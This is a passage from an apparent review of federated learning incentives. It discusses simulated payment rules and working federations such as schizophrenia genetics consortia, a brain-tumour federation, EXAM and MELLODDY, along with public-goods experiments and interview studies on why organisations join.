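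This outcome follows from the assumed payoffs, not from the accuracy of the model. Maleki and colleagues used a formula in which a participant's payoff rises in proportion to everyone's data, so another image is worth the same to a participant however many the others supply. If that value exceeds the cost, the participant contributes as much as it can; otherwise, it contributes nothing. No participant contributes less when others contribute more, so the test does not capture free-riding. The test also has only one equilibrium, so it cannot show whether the procedure would find the best of several.

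Payment rules look less promising in tests than in theory. In Meghrazi and colleagues' simulations of taxes and subsidies, described earlier, most participants would have done better alone.

Procaccia and colleagues tested part of their rule, under which a planner assigns contributions and reimburses them. Using FEMNIST again, they compared the total the planner assigned with the smallest total that would meet everyone's target. The planner assigned 1.67 times the minimum with five candidate models, 4.24 times with 25, and 4.20 times with 50. The two larger ratios exceed the limit of 3.3 in the earlier example with 1,000 candidates. The limit depends on the required confidence, which was 95% in that example but which they do not state for this test.

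If membership fees had to cover the reimbursements, members would pay up to about four times as much for data as necessary. For participants that cannot learn alone, that may still be better than having no model. The test involved no payments and no participants that could lie about their data, so it measured how wasteful the assignments are but not whether the rule keeps participants honest.

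## Results from working federations and data consortia

Real hospitals and companies decide what to contribute, unlike the simulated participants in benchmark experiments. Their federations show which incentives have worked in practice, but they rarely have a centrally trained model for comparison, and many do not report how well each member could have done alone.

### Schizophrenia genetics

Genetics is the clearest case of a problem that no group could solve alone. A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of patients and healthy people at a very large number of places to find variants that are more common in the patients. With about a million independent tests, many variants will seem linked to the disease by chance, so by convention geneticists accept a variant only if chance would produce a result at least as strong less than five times in 100 million.

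*Recent genetic findings in schizophrenia and their therapeutic relevance* gives the figures in the second row of this table, and *Genetic Variants from Large Cohorts and Familial Studies Implicate Common Mechanisms* gives the others. A locus is a stretch of DNA that contains at least one associated variant.

| Patients | Healthy controls | Loci found |
|---|---|---|
| 479 | 2,937 | 3 |
| About 21,000 | About 38,000 | 22 |
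| 36,989 | 113,075 | 108 |
| 76,755 | 243,649 | 287 |

The three loci in the first row had to meet a much looser standard. For the best known of them, *Mood Stabilizers in Psychiatric Disorders* reports a p-value below 0.0005. A million tests at that threshold would produce about 500 false positives.

Suppose a variant sits on 50% of chromosomes in healthy people and 52% in patients. A study the size of the one in the first row has about one chance in 100,000 of detecting it at the strict standard. The chance is about 87% for a study the size of the one in the second row, and detection is almost certain at the size in the third. For a single variant, then, the value of data barely rises at first and then rises steeply.

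The total number of loci rises more gradually, because common variants with larger effects reach the significance threshold earlier, but it still rose faster than the amount of data. If we count patients and controls together, the statistical information roughly doubled from the second row to the third and again from the third to the fourth, while the number of loci rose almost fivefold and then by a factor of 2.7. *Recent genetic findings in schizophrenia and their therapeutic relevance* cites an estimate that more than 8,000 variants contribute, so many weak ones remain to be found.

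No ordinary research group could have done this with its own patients. *No Reliable Association between Runs of Homozygosity and Schizophrenia* used 37 of the datasets used in the later studies, from 13 countries. The datasets averaged about 780 patients each (28,985 in total), and a study of that average size would again have about one chance in 100,000 of detecting the example variant. The larger sample also corrected an earlier analysis of 17 datasets, which had linked schizophrenia to long stretches of DNA that are identical on both chromosomes. New data from 22 studies did not confirm the link.

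Much of this pooling needed no raw data. Each group can analyse its own patients and send only its estimate $\beta_i$ of a variant's effect and the standard error $s_i$. The combined estimate is

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i \beta_i / s_i^2}{\sum_i 1/s_i^2},$$

which resembles a single round of federated averaging in which precise estimates count for more. But geneticists did not always work this way. Tansey, Owen and O'Donovan (2014), in *Schizophrenia Genetics*, give part of the credit to international consortia that were willing to share raw data and then merged into larger ones.

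It is less clear why the groups contributed. Journals published the loci, so a group that had stayed out could use them as easily as a member could. The finished list was therefore a pure public good, and self-interested groups should have waited for others to produce it. Authorship and research grant conditions probably gave them some reason to contribute. Most groups had also already collected their patients' DNA for their own studies, so contributing it took relatively little extra effort.

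Data from other populations were only a partial substitute. *Schizophrenia genetics in the genome-wide era*, a review of Japanese studies, reported that researchers had linked some of the 108 loci to schizophrenia in Japanese patients but had not properly examined most of them. The review predicted that Asian consortia would reach a "critical mass" for pooled analysis as more studies appeared. The term here refers to a large enough sample, not the level of participation at which joining becomes worthwhile.

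### Outlining brain tumours

Glioblastoma is a brain cancer that affects about three people in 100,000. Surgeons and radiotherapists need to know where the tumour ends, and drawing its outline on a scan takes an expert. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, describe a federation that trained a model to do this with 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents. (Six of the sites, with 590 patients, only supplied test cases.)

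The federation started from a model trained on 231 public cases from 16 sites. The researchers scored each outline from 0 to 1 by its overlap with an expert's. On the members' test cases, the public model scored 0.62 for the part of the tumour that surgeons remove. The final model did 33% better, which would make its score about 0.82. For the whole tumour the improvement was 16%, though the paper's abstract gives 23%. At sites that had taken no part in training, the improvements were 27% for the part surgeons remove and 16% for the whole tumour.

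These comparisons show the value of more data, but not what a hospital could have done alone, because the baseline was itself a pooled model. Pati and colleagues came closer to testing that by having the four largest sites, each with more than 200 patients, train separately. The four models combined did not differ significantly from the federation's model. But all four had the advantage of starting from the public model, and combining them is another form of pooling. The paper does not report how well any one of them did alone.

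Most of the benefit also came early. A preliminary model trained on data from 2,471 patients at 35 sites was much better than the public one. The final model used data from more than twice as many patients but was not significantly better on 154 outside cases, although a test of that size could miss a small improvement. The preliminary model's outlines already matched the experts' about as closely as experts' outlines match one another.

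The later sites therefore did a lot of work for little measurable gain. They had to get ethics approval, satisfy their security officers, convert their scans to a common format and have clinicians check or draw the outlines. They would have received the model anyway, since the federation released it to the public. The theory of free-riding predicts that such sites would not take part, though they could not have known in advance how little their data would add. The theory also leaves out other benefits of taking part. The project gave the sites free software for preparing and labelling scans, which 84% said they would use for other work, and the paper lists more than 250 authors.

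A few contributions fell short, apparently by accident. One site contributed 46 cases with badly drawn outlines, but the joint model continued to improve, probably because 46 cases were too few to matter. The organisers could not easily inspect data that never left the hospital, and they found the less obvious labelling errors only after training had ended. Another six sites expected to be late, so the organisers used their data for testing instead of training.

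### Predicting which Covid-19 patients need oxygen

During the Covid-19 pandemic, 20 institutes trained a model called EXAM, which predicts how much oxygen a patient will need 24 and 72 hours after arriving at the emergency department. It uses a chest X-ray and 19 items from the patient's record, such as age, vital signs and blood tests. The institutes had 16,148 cases between them.

This federation compared its model with the local models its members trained alone. Tested on each member's own patients, the local models had an average AUROC of 0.795 for the 24-hour prediction, and the federated model averaged 0.920. Tested on the patients of all members, the local models averaged only 0.667. Hospitals with little data gained a lot, as did hospitals that had seen almost no severe cases, one of which had only two such cases in its test set.

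A small hospital could also have borrowed a model from a larger one. The researchers tested models from five Boston-area sites, and the federated model beat those too. They concluded that sites with small datasets could hardly have built a good deep-learning model alone. That is plausible, but they set no minimum score for a usable model, and an average of 0.795 is well above chance. The results are stronger evidence that collaboration brought a large improvement than that it was necessary.

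Contributing took the hospitals unusually little work. They had already recorded all the inputs, and the correct answer for each patient was the oxygen treatment that the patient had received, so nobody had to label anything. Using treatments as the correct answers also introduced error, because many doctors gave high-flow oxygen as a precaution early in the pandemic. One US hospital group had built an earlier version of the model, so the others had evidence that the idea could work. In return, every member received the finished model when hospitals badly needed help with triage.

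Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, used records of 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals to predict deaths. Federated training raised the average AUROC by 0.060 with a small neural network, by 0.053 with random forests (which combine many decision trees), and by only 0.002 with logistic regression. The substantial gains were at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients.

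This fits the statistical theory, in which complicated models need more data. It also suggests that a hospital with too little data can look for partners or choose a simpler model.

### A rare cancer

Anal cancer makes up about 0.3% of cancers. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models* (Theophanous, Lønne and colleagues, 2026) describes atomCAT, a consortium that grew from a three-centre pilot to a network of 16 centres in Europe and Australia. Fourteen centres with 1,428 patients trained models to predict how patients will fare after treatment, and the other two, with 277 patients, tested them. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model at one centre with 210 patients.

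The table gives each model's score on the test patients. The score is the probability that the model assigns the higher risk to whichever of two patients has the bad outcome first, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Outcome | One centre | 14 centres |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| No return of the cancer near its original site | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| No spread to distant parts of the body | 0.62 | 0.79 |

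The consortium calculated in advance that 1,428 patients were enough for a model with eight parameters. If the requirement grows in proportion, 210 patients would be enough for only one parameter, and the average centre, with about 100, would have too few even for that. By this standard, the centres could not have studied the question separately.

But the comparison in the table probably exaggerates the benefit. The single-centre model had to use the same specification as the joint one, which was too complex for 210 patients. A centre working alone would sensibly have picked one or two factors, such as tumour size, and might have done better than 0.60. The comparison also covers only one of the 14 centres.

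Pooling limited the centres to factors that nearly all of them recorded, so they had to leave out HIV and HPV infection, which they considered clinically relevant. Adding more patients could not settle whether higher radiation doses help, because doctors tend to give higher doses to patients with more advanced disease. Theophanous and colleagues expect a randomised trial to answer that question.

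Legal rules gave the centres a reason to choose federated learning over a central database. Each centre needed approval from its own ethics committee or an equivalent body, but keeping the records in place let the centres avoid complicated data-sharing agreements. The approving bodies also waived individual consent or deemed it unnecessary, partly because the records stayed in place. The consortium formed in 2021 and published these results in 2026.

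### Ten drug companies

MELLODDY, the best-known federation of competitors, ran from 2019 to 2022. Ten pharmaceutical companies trained models to predict how small molecules behave in laboratory tests, such as whether they poison cells or block a certain protein. According to the results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), the data covered more than 21 million molecules and 40,000 tests, with over 2.6 billion measurements.

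The ten companies did not have to reveal what they were working on. Each company's model had two parts. The companies jointly trained a common part, which learned to describe molecules in a useful way, and each company trained a private part that used those descriptions to predict the results of its own tests. The server had access only to the sum of the companies' updates to the common part.

All ten companies' models improved, but only modestly. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that the companies' own models scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on yes-or-no predictions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Federated training closed about 4% of the remaining gap to perfection, so a score of 0.70 would have become 0.712. For predictions of a quantity, it closed about 2%. Every company already had a working model, so MELLODDY does not show that collaboration can solve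 a problem that members could not solve alone.

Averages may hide larger gains on some tasks. *MELLODDY* reports markedly bigger improvements for tests of drug safety and of how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a chemist whom the project's leader once supervised, notes that some tasks improved by up to 20%. The models could also make confident predictions about more molecules. *Paper comment* puts the median increase at 5.5%, which would mean another 55,000 molecules in a library of a million, while *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts it at 12%. Most of the extra predictions were that a molecule would have no effect, which helps rule out candidates but is less exciting than finding one.

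People disagree about who gained most. Andrew Buchanan, who used to work at the member company AstraZeneca, told Amsen (2026), in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, that companies that contributed a lot of data did not get much out, while those that contributed little got more. *Gaps in AI-Driven Pharmacokinetic Property Prediction for Early Drug Development* argues that even large contributors benefited. These accounts can both be right, because *MELLODDY* found that returns diminished as the volume of data grew, so a company with a large archive would gain something from its partners, but less than a company with a small one.

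This inequality did not lead the companies to hold back much. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the official project report to the EU, states that all ten contributed the better part of the discovery data they had accumulated. There are several likely reasons:

- The data already existed, so the companies had to pay for formatting them but not for new experiments. Their decision was closer to the theoretical game in which participants only choose whether to join.
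- The EU and the companies shared the bill, which Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022) puts at €18 million.
- An independent party audited the platform's security before the companies relied on it.
- Members were free to use any predictions that came out of the project, as its leader told Bio-IT World's *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development* (2019).

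The split model may also have helped. A company needed data on its own tests to train the private part of the model that predicted their results, so an outsider with no data would have gained little from joining. A company could still, in principle, have free-ridden by keeping some data out of the joint training and using them only for its private part. Rewarding members for what they added would have been hard, because the server had no access to individual updates.

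All ten companies in MELLODDY had large archives and working models, so the project avoided the hardest case of sharing between competitors, in which one firm has a strong lead to protect. Starting was still difficult, and *Paper comment* describes the process as painful.

Rivals do not always need federated learning to cooperate. In a European project called eTRANSAFE, drug companies shared information from more than 10,000 safety studies, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*. *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology* argues that confidentiality and intellectual property make it unfeasible for such companies to merge their private datasets. But telling rivals that a compound is toxic saves everyone money and probably gives away less than telling them which compounds look promising.

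### Access in exchange for data

Some newer projects have explicit rules about who can join. In 2025, the drug company Eli Lilly launched TuneLab, a platform that lets other companies use some of Lilly's prediction models in return for letting Lilly train the models on their data. Amsen reports that more than 600 companies applied and about 50 had been accepted by April 2026. Lilly interviews applicants to check, among other things, how rigorous their science is.

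Unlike plain sharing, TuneLab gives no access to a company that offers no data. It also avoids the problem of critical mass, because Lilly's models work before anyone else joins and the first outside member can benefit without waiting for a second. The interviews address the problem of hidden data quality. Amsen gives no figures on how much the models have improved.

Other projects in the industry had not produced results by then. Five companies were running a pilot called FAITE for antibodies and other biological drugs. The AI Structural Biology Network planned to use its members' private data to train OpenFold3, a public model that predicts the structure of proteins and the molecules bound to them. The improved model would be available to everybody, which would be unusually generous.

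Some MELLODDY participants have begun to doubt that combining existing archives is the best approach. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca told Amsen that the bottleneck is the diversity of the data. Companies have mostly tested similar molecules against known diseases, so ten archives may have the same gaps as one. Federated learning lets companies learn from data that already exist, but it does not fund the experiments needed to fill those gaps. Engkvist suggested that companies might do better to generate new data together and publish them. AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, a project that does this for interactions between proteins and small molecules.

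### Grants and local vetoes

In Canada and Europe, public money is now the main incentive for hospitals to join federations. ICT&health's *Canada builds national health data network for AI* reports that a Canadian fund received more than 200 expressions of interest and selected 14 projects with 55 partners in September 2026. The projects must use a common federated platform, and the federal government has paid C$49 million for it. Such a grant can cover the cost of joining before there is a model to benefit from.

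On the Canadian platform, a researcher can see which hospitals hold relevant records and how many, but must get each hospital's approval before analysing them, according to Digital Health Discovery Platform's *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action*. A hospital can therefore join the network without committing to contribute to any particular model. This makes joining less risky, but a project that needs ten hospitals must get approval from all ten. The platform was still under development in October 2026.

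DataTools4Heart, a European heart-disease project, has run its software on real records at seven hospitals. ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform* describes the changes the team had to make, including tools to catch coding errors earlier, ways of handling missing data and an easier procedure for connecting a hospital. This is fixed setup work that a hospital must do before it contributes any cases, and models that include only a cost per data point leave it out.

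### Federations that leave no record

Federations that never form produce no results, and the members of a failed federation have little reason to publish theirs. More than 180 of the Canadian proposals and about 550 of the applications to TuneLab did not go forward. Some of those applicants may have found other partners, but there will be no local and federated scores to compare for the rest.

Selective publication can also make federated training appear to help when it does not. If federated training made no real difference, random error in the measured gain had a standard deviation of three percentage points, and federations published only positive gains, the average published gain would be 2.4 points. An effect of that size could explain some of the smaller published improvements, but not EXAM's 12.5 points. The schizophrenia results are even less likely to be a product of selective publication,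 because the standard of proof was so strict. The atomCAT researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to keep only the favourable analyses.

The members that appear in published results are also unusual. The four largest sites in the brain-tumour federation were major cancer centres with their own computing laboratories, and 88% of the sites used a dedicated workstation. A hospital without the staff to prepare its data or answer a security review cannot take part, however much it would gain. The Brazilian study found the largest gains in small hospitals, which are probably also the least able to pay the fixed costs of joining.

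Few of the published models had reached patients when their developers described them. Pati and colleagues could cite only two earlier medical federations outside simulations, one of them EXAM. The institutes behind EXAM planned to test it on new patients before seeking regulatory approval, and the brain-tumour federation released its models for others to evaluate. Theophanous and colleagues present theirs as a basis for future decision tools. A hospital that joined any of these federations to get a model for its clinic would have had to wait for further testing, even after training succeeded.

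## Behavioural experiments, interviews and surveys

Equilibrium models assume that participants work out which choice benefits them most and then make it. To find out how people actually behave, researchers have run experiments, mostly with small sums of money, and asked hospitals and firms about federated learning.

### Reaching a threshold with money

In a threshold public-goods game, each player receives some money and decides, without consulting the others, how much of it to put into a common pot. If the pot reaches a set amount, every player gets a benefit, including those who put in nothing. Alberti and Cartwright (2010), in *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?*, write the payoff of player $i$ as

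$$u_i = \begin{cases} E - c_i + V & \text{if } \sum_j c_j \ge T \\ E & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $E$ is the money each player starts with, $c_i$ is the player's contribution, $T$ is the threshold and $V$ is the benefit. This version includes a refund, so players get their contributions back if the group falls short. Any money above the threshold is lost.

Suppose five players have £10 each, the threshold is £25 and the benefit is £10 each. If everyone gives £5, they all end up with £15, and anyone who gave less would lose the benefit. As with the eight hospitals in the running example, this is one of many equilibria. Nobody giving anything is another, because no player can reach the threshold alone.

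Although everyone gains when the group succeeds, groups typically succeed only 40% to 60% of the time, according to a 2000 meta-analysis by Croson and Marks that Alberti and Cartwright cite.

Karimireddy and colleagues thought that participants were unlikely to contribute nothing when they would all do better by contributing, and the experiments partly support them. In Alberti and Cartwright's experiment, total contributions fluctuated around the threshold instead of collapsing to zero, which means many of the failures were probably near misses. A federation could recover from a near miss more easily than the players could, because hospitals keep the scans they have labelled and can add more later.

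Groups succeed more often when the benefit is large compared with each player's equal share of the threshold. In the example, this ratio, the step return, is £10/£5 = 2, and the absolute gain is £10 − £5 = £5. A larger absolute gain tends to go with less success in the early rounds but more success once players have had practice.

The earlier licensing rule, under which a model needed 10,000 scans to be worth anything, closely resembles this game. At $640 per scan, the step return is 2 for 16 hospitals and 8 for 64, so the larger group should find it easier to succeed. However, the experiments that Alberti and Cartwright compare used groups of five or ten. In a group of 64, each hospital might be more likely to hope the others will reach 10,000 scans without it.

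Alberti and Cartwright also tested whether groups do better when players have more to give. They put 120 students into groups of five, which played 25 rounds anonymously and learned the group's total after each one. Groups succeeded relatively often when players had either little money or a lot. Players with little money had to give most of it, so nobody could rely on the others to contribute instead, while groups with a lot could easily afford the threshold. When players had a moderate amount, some could give less without making success impossible, and the success rate fell over time.

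This pattern is tentative because each setting had only four or five groups. If it holds for data, it is encouraging for rare diseases, because hospitals that barely have enough patients between them cannot free-ride without losing the model.

### Refunds and communication

A refund should help most when the group needs everything its players have. If five players have £5 each and the threshold is £25, a player can give all £5 without risk, because the money is returned if anyone else gives less. Without a refund, the player would lose the £5 in that case, and Alberti and Cartwright note that groups coordinate badly in similar games.

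Refunds, though, have generally made less difference than one might expect. Earlier experiments, including one by Marks and Croson in 1998, found that changing the refund rule altered how widely contributions varied but had little effect on how often groups succeeded. A refund protects players from losing money if the group fails, but they can still gain by giving slightly less and letting someone else make up the difference.

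The hours a radiologist spends labelling scans cannot be refunded, but a federation could achieve much the same effect as a refund by asking for pledges first and starting the work only if enough is pledged. This might work better than the experiments with money suggest if, as in Hu and colleagues' analysis, a hospital must either contribute its whole dataset or go without the model.

The students in Alberti and Cartwright's experiment could not talk to one another. In another experiment that Alberti and Cartwright cite, the researchers suggested how much each player should give, with little effect. A suggestion is a weak form of communication compared with negotiating for months and signing a contract, as hospitals can do, so the laboratory success rates are a poor guide to how often a negotiated federation would get enough data.

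### Giving without a threshold

In an ordinary public-goods game, every contribution produces some benefit, however little the others give. *Providing personal information to the benefit of others* (Rockenbach, Sadrieh and Schielke, 2020) used a typical version. Four players start with 20 units each. A player earns €0.30 for each unit they keep, while each unit they contribute pays €0.12 to every player, including them. If everyone contributes everything, each player leaves with €9.60 instead of €6. But a player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything leaves with €13.20, and keeping everything is the most profitable choice whatever the others do.

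Many people contribute anyway. *Cooperation in the Age of COVID-19* (2020) cites a 1995 experiment by the economist James Andreoni in which 75% of participants cooperated on average. About half of this cooperation came from kindness and half from confusion about the payoffs. In a 1981 study, economics graduate students behaved more like the selfish players that theory assumes. A hospital with lawyers and financial analysts may be less easily confused than a student, so the 75% figure probably overstates how much institutions would contribute.

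When people play the ordinary game repeatedly, contributions typically decline. A threshold can prevent this, because a player who cuts back may lose the whole benefit. The better comparison for a federation depends on its accuracy curve. If each extra scan improves the model a little, as most measured learning curves suggest, members may slowly reduce their contributions. If a weak model is useless, members are more likely to keep contributing once they have built a useful one, but they may never get there.

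The two games also differ in how well researchers have tested them in large groups. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines data from ordinary games with groups of 3 to 100 players, which are similar in size to federations of institutions.

Neither game tests the difficulties that are specific to data. Players contribute money, which does not vary in quality, whereas a hospital can contribute badly labelled scans. Players also do not compete for the same patients or need an ethics committee's permission to contribute. The games are most useful for showing whether people can coordinate when these difficulties are absent.

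### Contributing information

Few experiments, if any, seem to let people choose how much data to contribute to a real shared model and then give them that model. The closest ones study people who give personal information for other purposes.

Rockenbach and colleagues ran their game a second time with information instead of money. Players received 20 questions about themselves, and answering one had the same effect on payoffs as contributing a unit of money. Answering cost money in some sessions and was free in others. The researchers conclude that people may provide substantially less information than money. Even when answering was free, players withheld some answers, especially to questions that made people uncomfortable. Questions that were hard to answer deterred them less.

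This would affect which data a shared model lacks, as well as how much. If patients are most reluctant to share records of embarrassing conditions, the model will be weakest on those conditions. The experiment did not test this, because nobody trained a model on the answers and a false answer counted as much as a true one.

In *The Social Dilemma of Big Data*, Hillebrand and Hornuf (2021) asked 1,696 US online workers to imagine donating personal data to a database that would work only if enough people contributed. The database would run a digital assistant that helped its users live more healthily or cut their carbon emissions. Average willingness to donate was 54 on a scale from 1 to 100. This is barely above the study's neutral score of 50, though Hillebrand and Hornuf present it as a tendency to donate.

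Willingness to donate was 58 when the stated risk of a leak was lowest and about 53 when it was 10% or 20%. The lowest risk was given as both 0.001% and 1 in 1,000, which differ by a factor of 100. Larger benefits did not make people more willing to donate, for example when the assistant would save each user five days of illness a year instead of one. However, participants who saw the larger benefits did not rate the assistant's impact any higher, so the result does not show that people ignore a benefit they have noticed.

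Participants who expected others to donate were more willing to do so themselves. One would expect this near a critical mass, whereas simple free-riding would produce the opposite. But willing participants may have assumed that others thought as they did, and Hillebrand and Hornuf did not vary these expectations experimentally.

Nobody in that study had to hand over any data, whereas *Collective Privacy Recovery* (Pournaras, Ballandies and colleagues, 2023) recorded more than 27,000 real decisions about sharing smartphone sensor data. Participants responded to 64 requests that differed in the type of data, who wanted it and why, and chose how much to share, from none to all of it. When the researchers offered rewards, participants gave up about 45% of the privacy they had kept when sharing without pay.

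Before sharing anything, participants also rated how sensitive they found each type of data, recipient and purpose. These ratings correlated fairly well with their unpaid choices (0.63), but did not reliably predict how much privacy they kept once they were offered rewards. Attitude surveys may therefore be poor predictors of what people will do when a federation pays them.

Pournaras and colleagues also report that coordinated sharing would meet a service's needs at about 11% lower cost than rewarded sharing. This does not show that people can coordinate, because software made the selection afterwards from choices that participants had made separately.

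### Why organisations join or refuse

*Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) is an interview study of 21 people who had worked on federated learning between organisations, mainly in healthcare and finance. The interviews covered how each project had started, how far it had got and what stood in its way. About half described systems already in use. Only four worked for organisations that held data. Ten worked for platforms, which supply software and coordination, and seven were researchers.

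The organisations interested in federated learning generally had small datasets and expected to gain a lot from having more. Projects did best when they met an immediate need for data. One researcher said a finance project failed because the researchers had wanted it more than the company did.

Many organisations did not know what federated learning was, or saw no reason to replace systems that already worked. Some were not ready for machine learning at all, and one interviewee said many companies still keep their data in Excel sheets. Even interested partners had to agree on file formats and what to call each item before they could train anything. Some hospital IT departments would not give a project the administrator access it needed. Each organisation's legal team also had to approve, so a disagreement inside one organisation could hold up everyone.

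Other people who have worked on such projects describe similar problems. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, a commentary from a project that linked nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries, concludes that governance and trust mattered far more than sophisticated algorithms. *Development and Design of FLKit* (2026) presents a guide for newcomers because some teams stall when they don't know where to start.

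The organisations interviewed described a different form of free-riding from the one in the theory. They worried that those with the least or worst data would gain the most from a shared model. A hospital with 4,000 cases may see the exchange as unfair even if a hospital with only 40 cases contributes all of them.

Federations usually deal with this by admitting organisations of similar size, requiring roughly equal contributions and giving everyone the same model. All the interviewees said their projects relied on contracts, which can specify what data each member must supply and the penalties for breaking the agreement. A large enough penalty removes the temptation to hold back, so members do not need accuracy shaping or Shapley values. Kuo and colleagues found that organisations and platforms were not actively considering such schemes.

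Equal contributions prevent members from holding back, but they also exclude hospitals that have little to give, which is a serious drawback for those that cannot learn alone. One interviewee expected the first major project in finance to come from two big banks, because a small company has neither the data nor the influence to start one. Another suggested that two small competitors might work together against a larger one.

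*New ways to use imaging data in cardiovascular research* (Williams, MacArthur and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey and workshop with people involved in heart-imaging research in the UK. Of the 67 who answered the survey in November 2021, 18% were using federated learning, 4% had used it before, 31% planned to and 46% had neither used it nor planned to. All the current users worked at universities. Workshop participants then discussed the advantages and challenges of federated learning. The table compares their concerns with those from the interviews.

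| Concern | Interviews by Kuo and colleagues | Workshop by Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and ethical approval | A major obstacle, since every organisation has to agree | Some expected fewer barriers, others new ones |
| Staff time and skills | Few people have all the expertise a project needs | Each site needs time, expertise and equipment |
| Data preparation | Partners need a common format before training | Quality control is harder, and sites may duplicate work |
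| Intellectual property | A major concern where data give a competitive advantage | Unclear who would own what members produce together |
| Unequal contributions or free-riding | A major concern, mostly about who benefits more | Not on the list |

Neither study ranks the obstacles exactly, but free-riding does not appear to be the main one. Lack of awareness and poorly prepared data can stop a project before the partners negotiate contributions. Fairness may matter more later, which could explain why the workshop did not list it. Almost half of survey respondents had no plans to use federated learning, and academic researchers may worry less about rivals than companies do.

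The workshop's participants saw research on rare diseases as one of the main benefits, but warned that hospitals without technical staff could be left out, along with their patients. Patient representatives wanted clearer explanations of how the technology works. Many patients would probably need them, since *Patient Perceptions on Data Sharing and Applying Artificial Intelligence* (Aggarwal, Farag and colleagues, 2021) found that 408 patients at a UK teaching hospital generally knew little about the subject beforehand.

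People's stated reasons may differ from their real ones. A manager who fears helping a competitor may find it easier to blame data-protection law, and few would admit to planning to free-ride. Respondents also tend to have an interest in the technology, so organisations that refused at once are largely missing.

Supporting data sharing in principle is also easier than providing data. In *Perceptions and knowledge of machine learning for paediatric related decision support*, a survey of senior emergency clinicians in the UK and Ireland, 92% agreed that making data available for research was valuable. When asked how much of their data would be accessible, 28% said some of it, and another 28% said none or were unsure. The question was about a shared repository, so federated learning might remove some of the data-protection worries behind those answers. It would not help a hospital whose records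 are not in a usable form.
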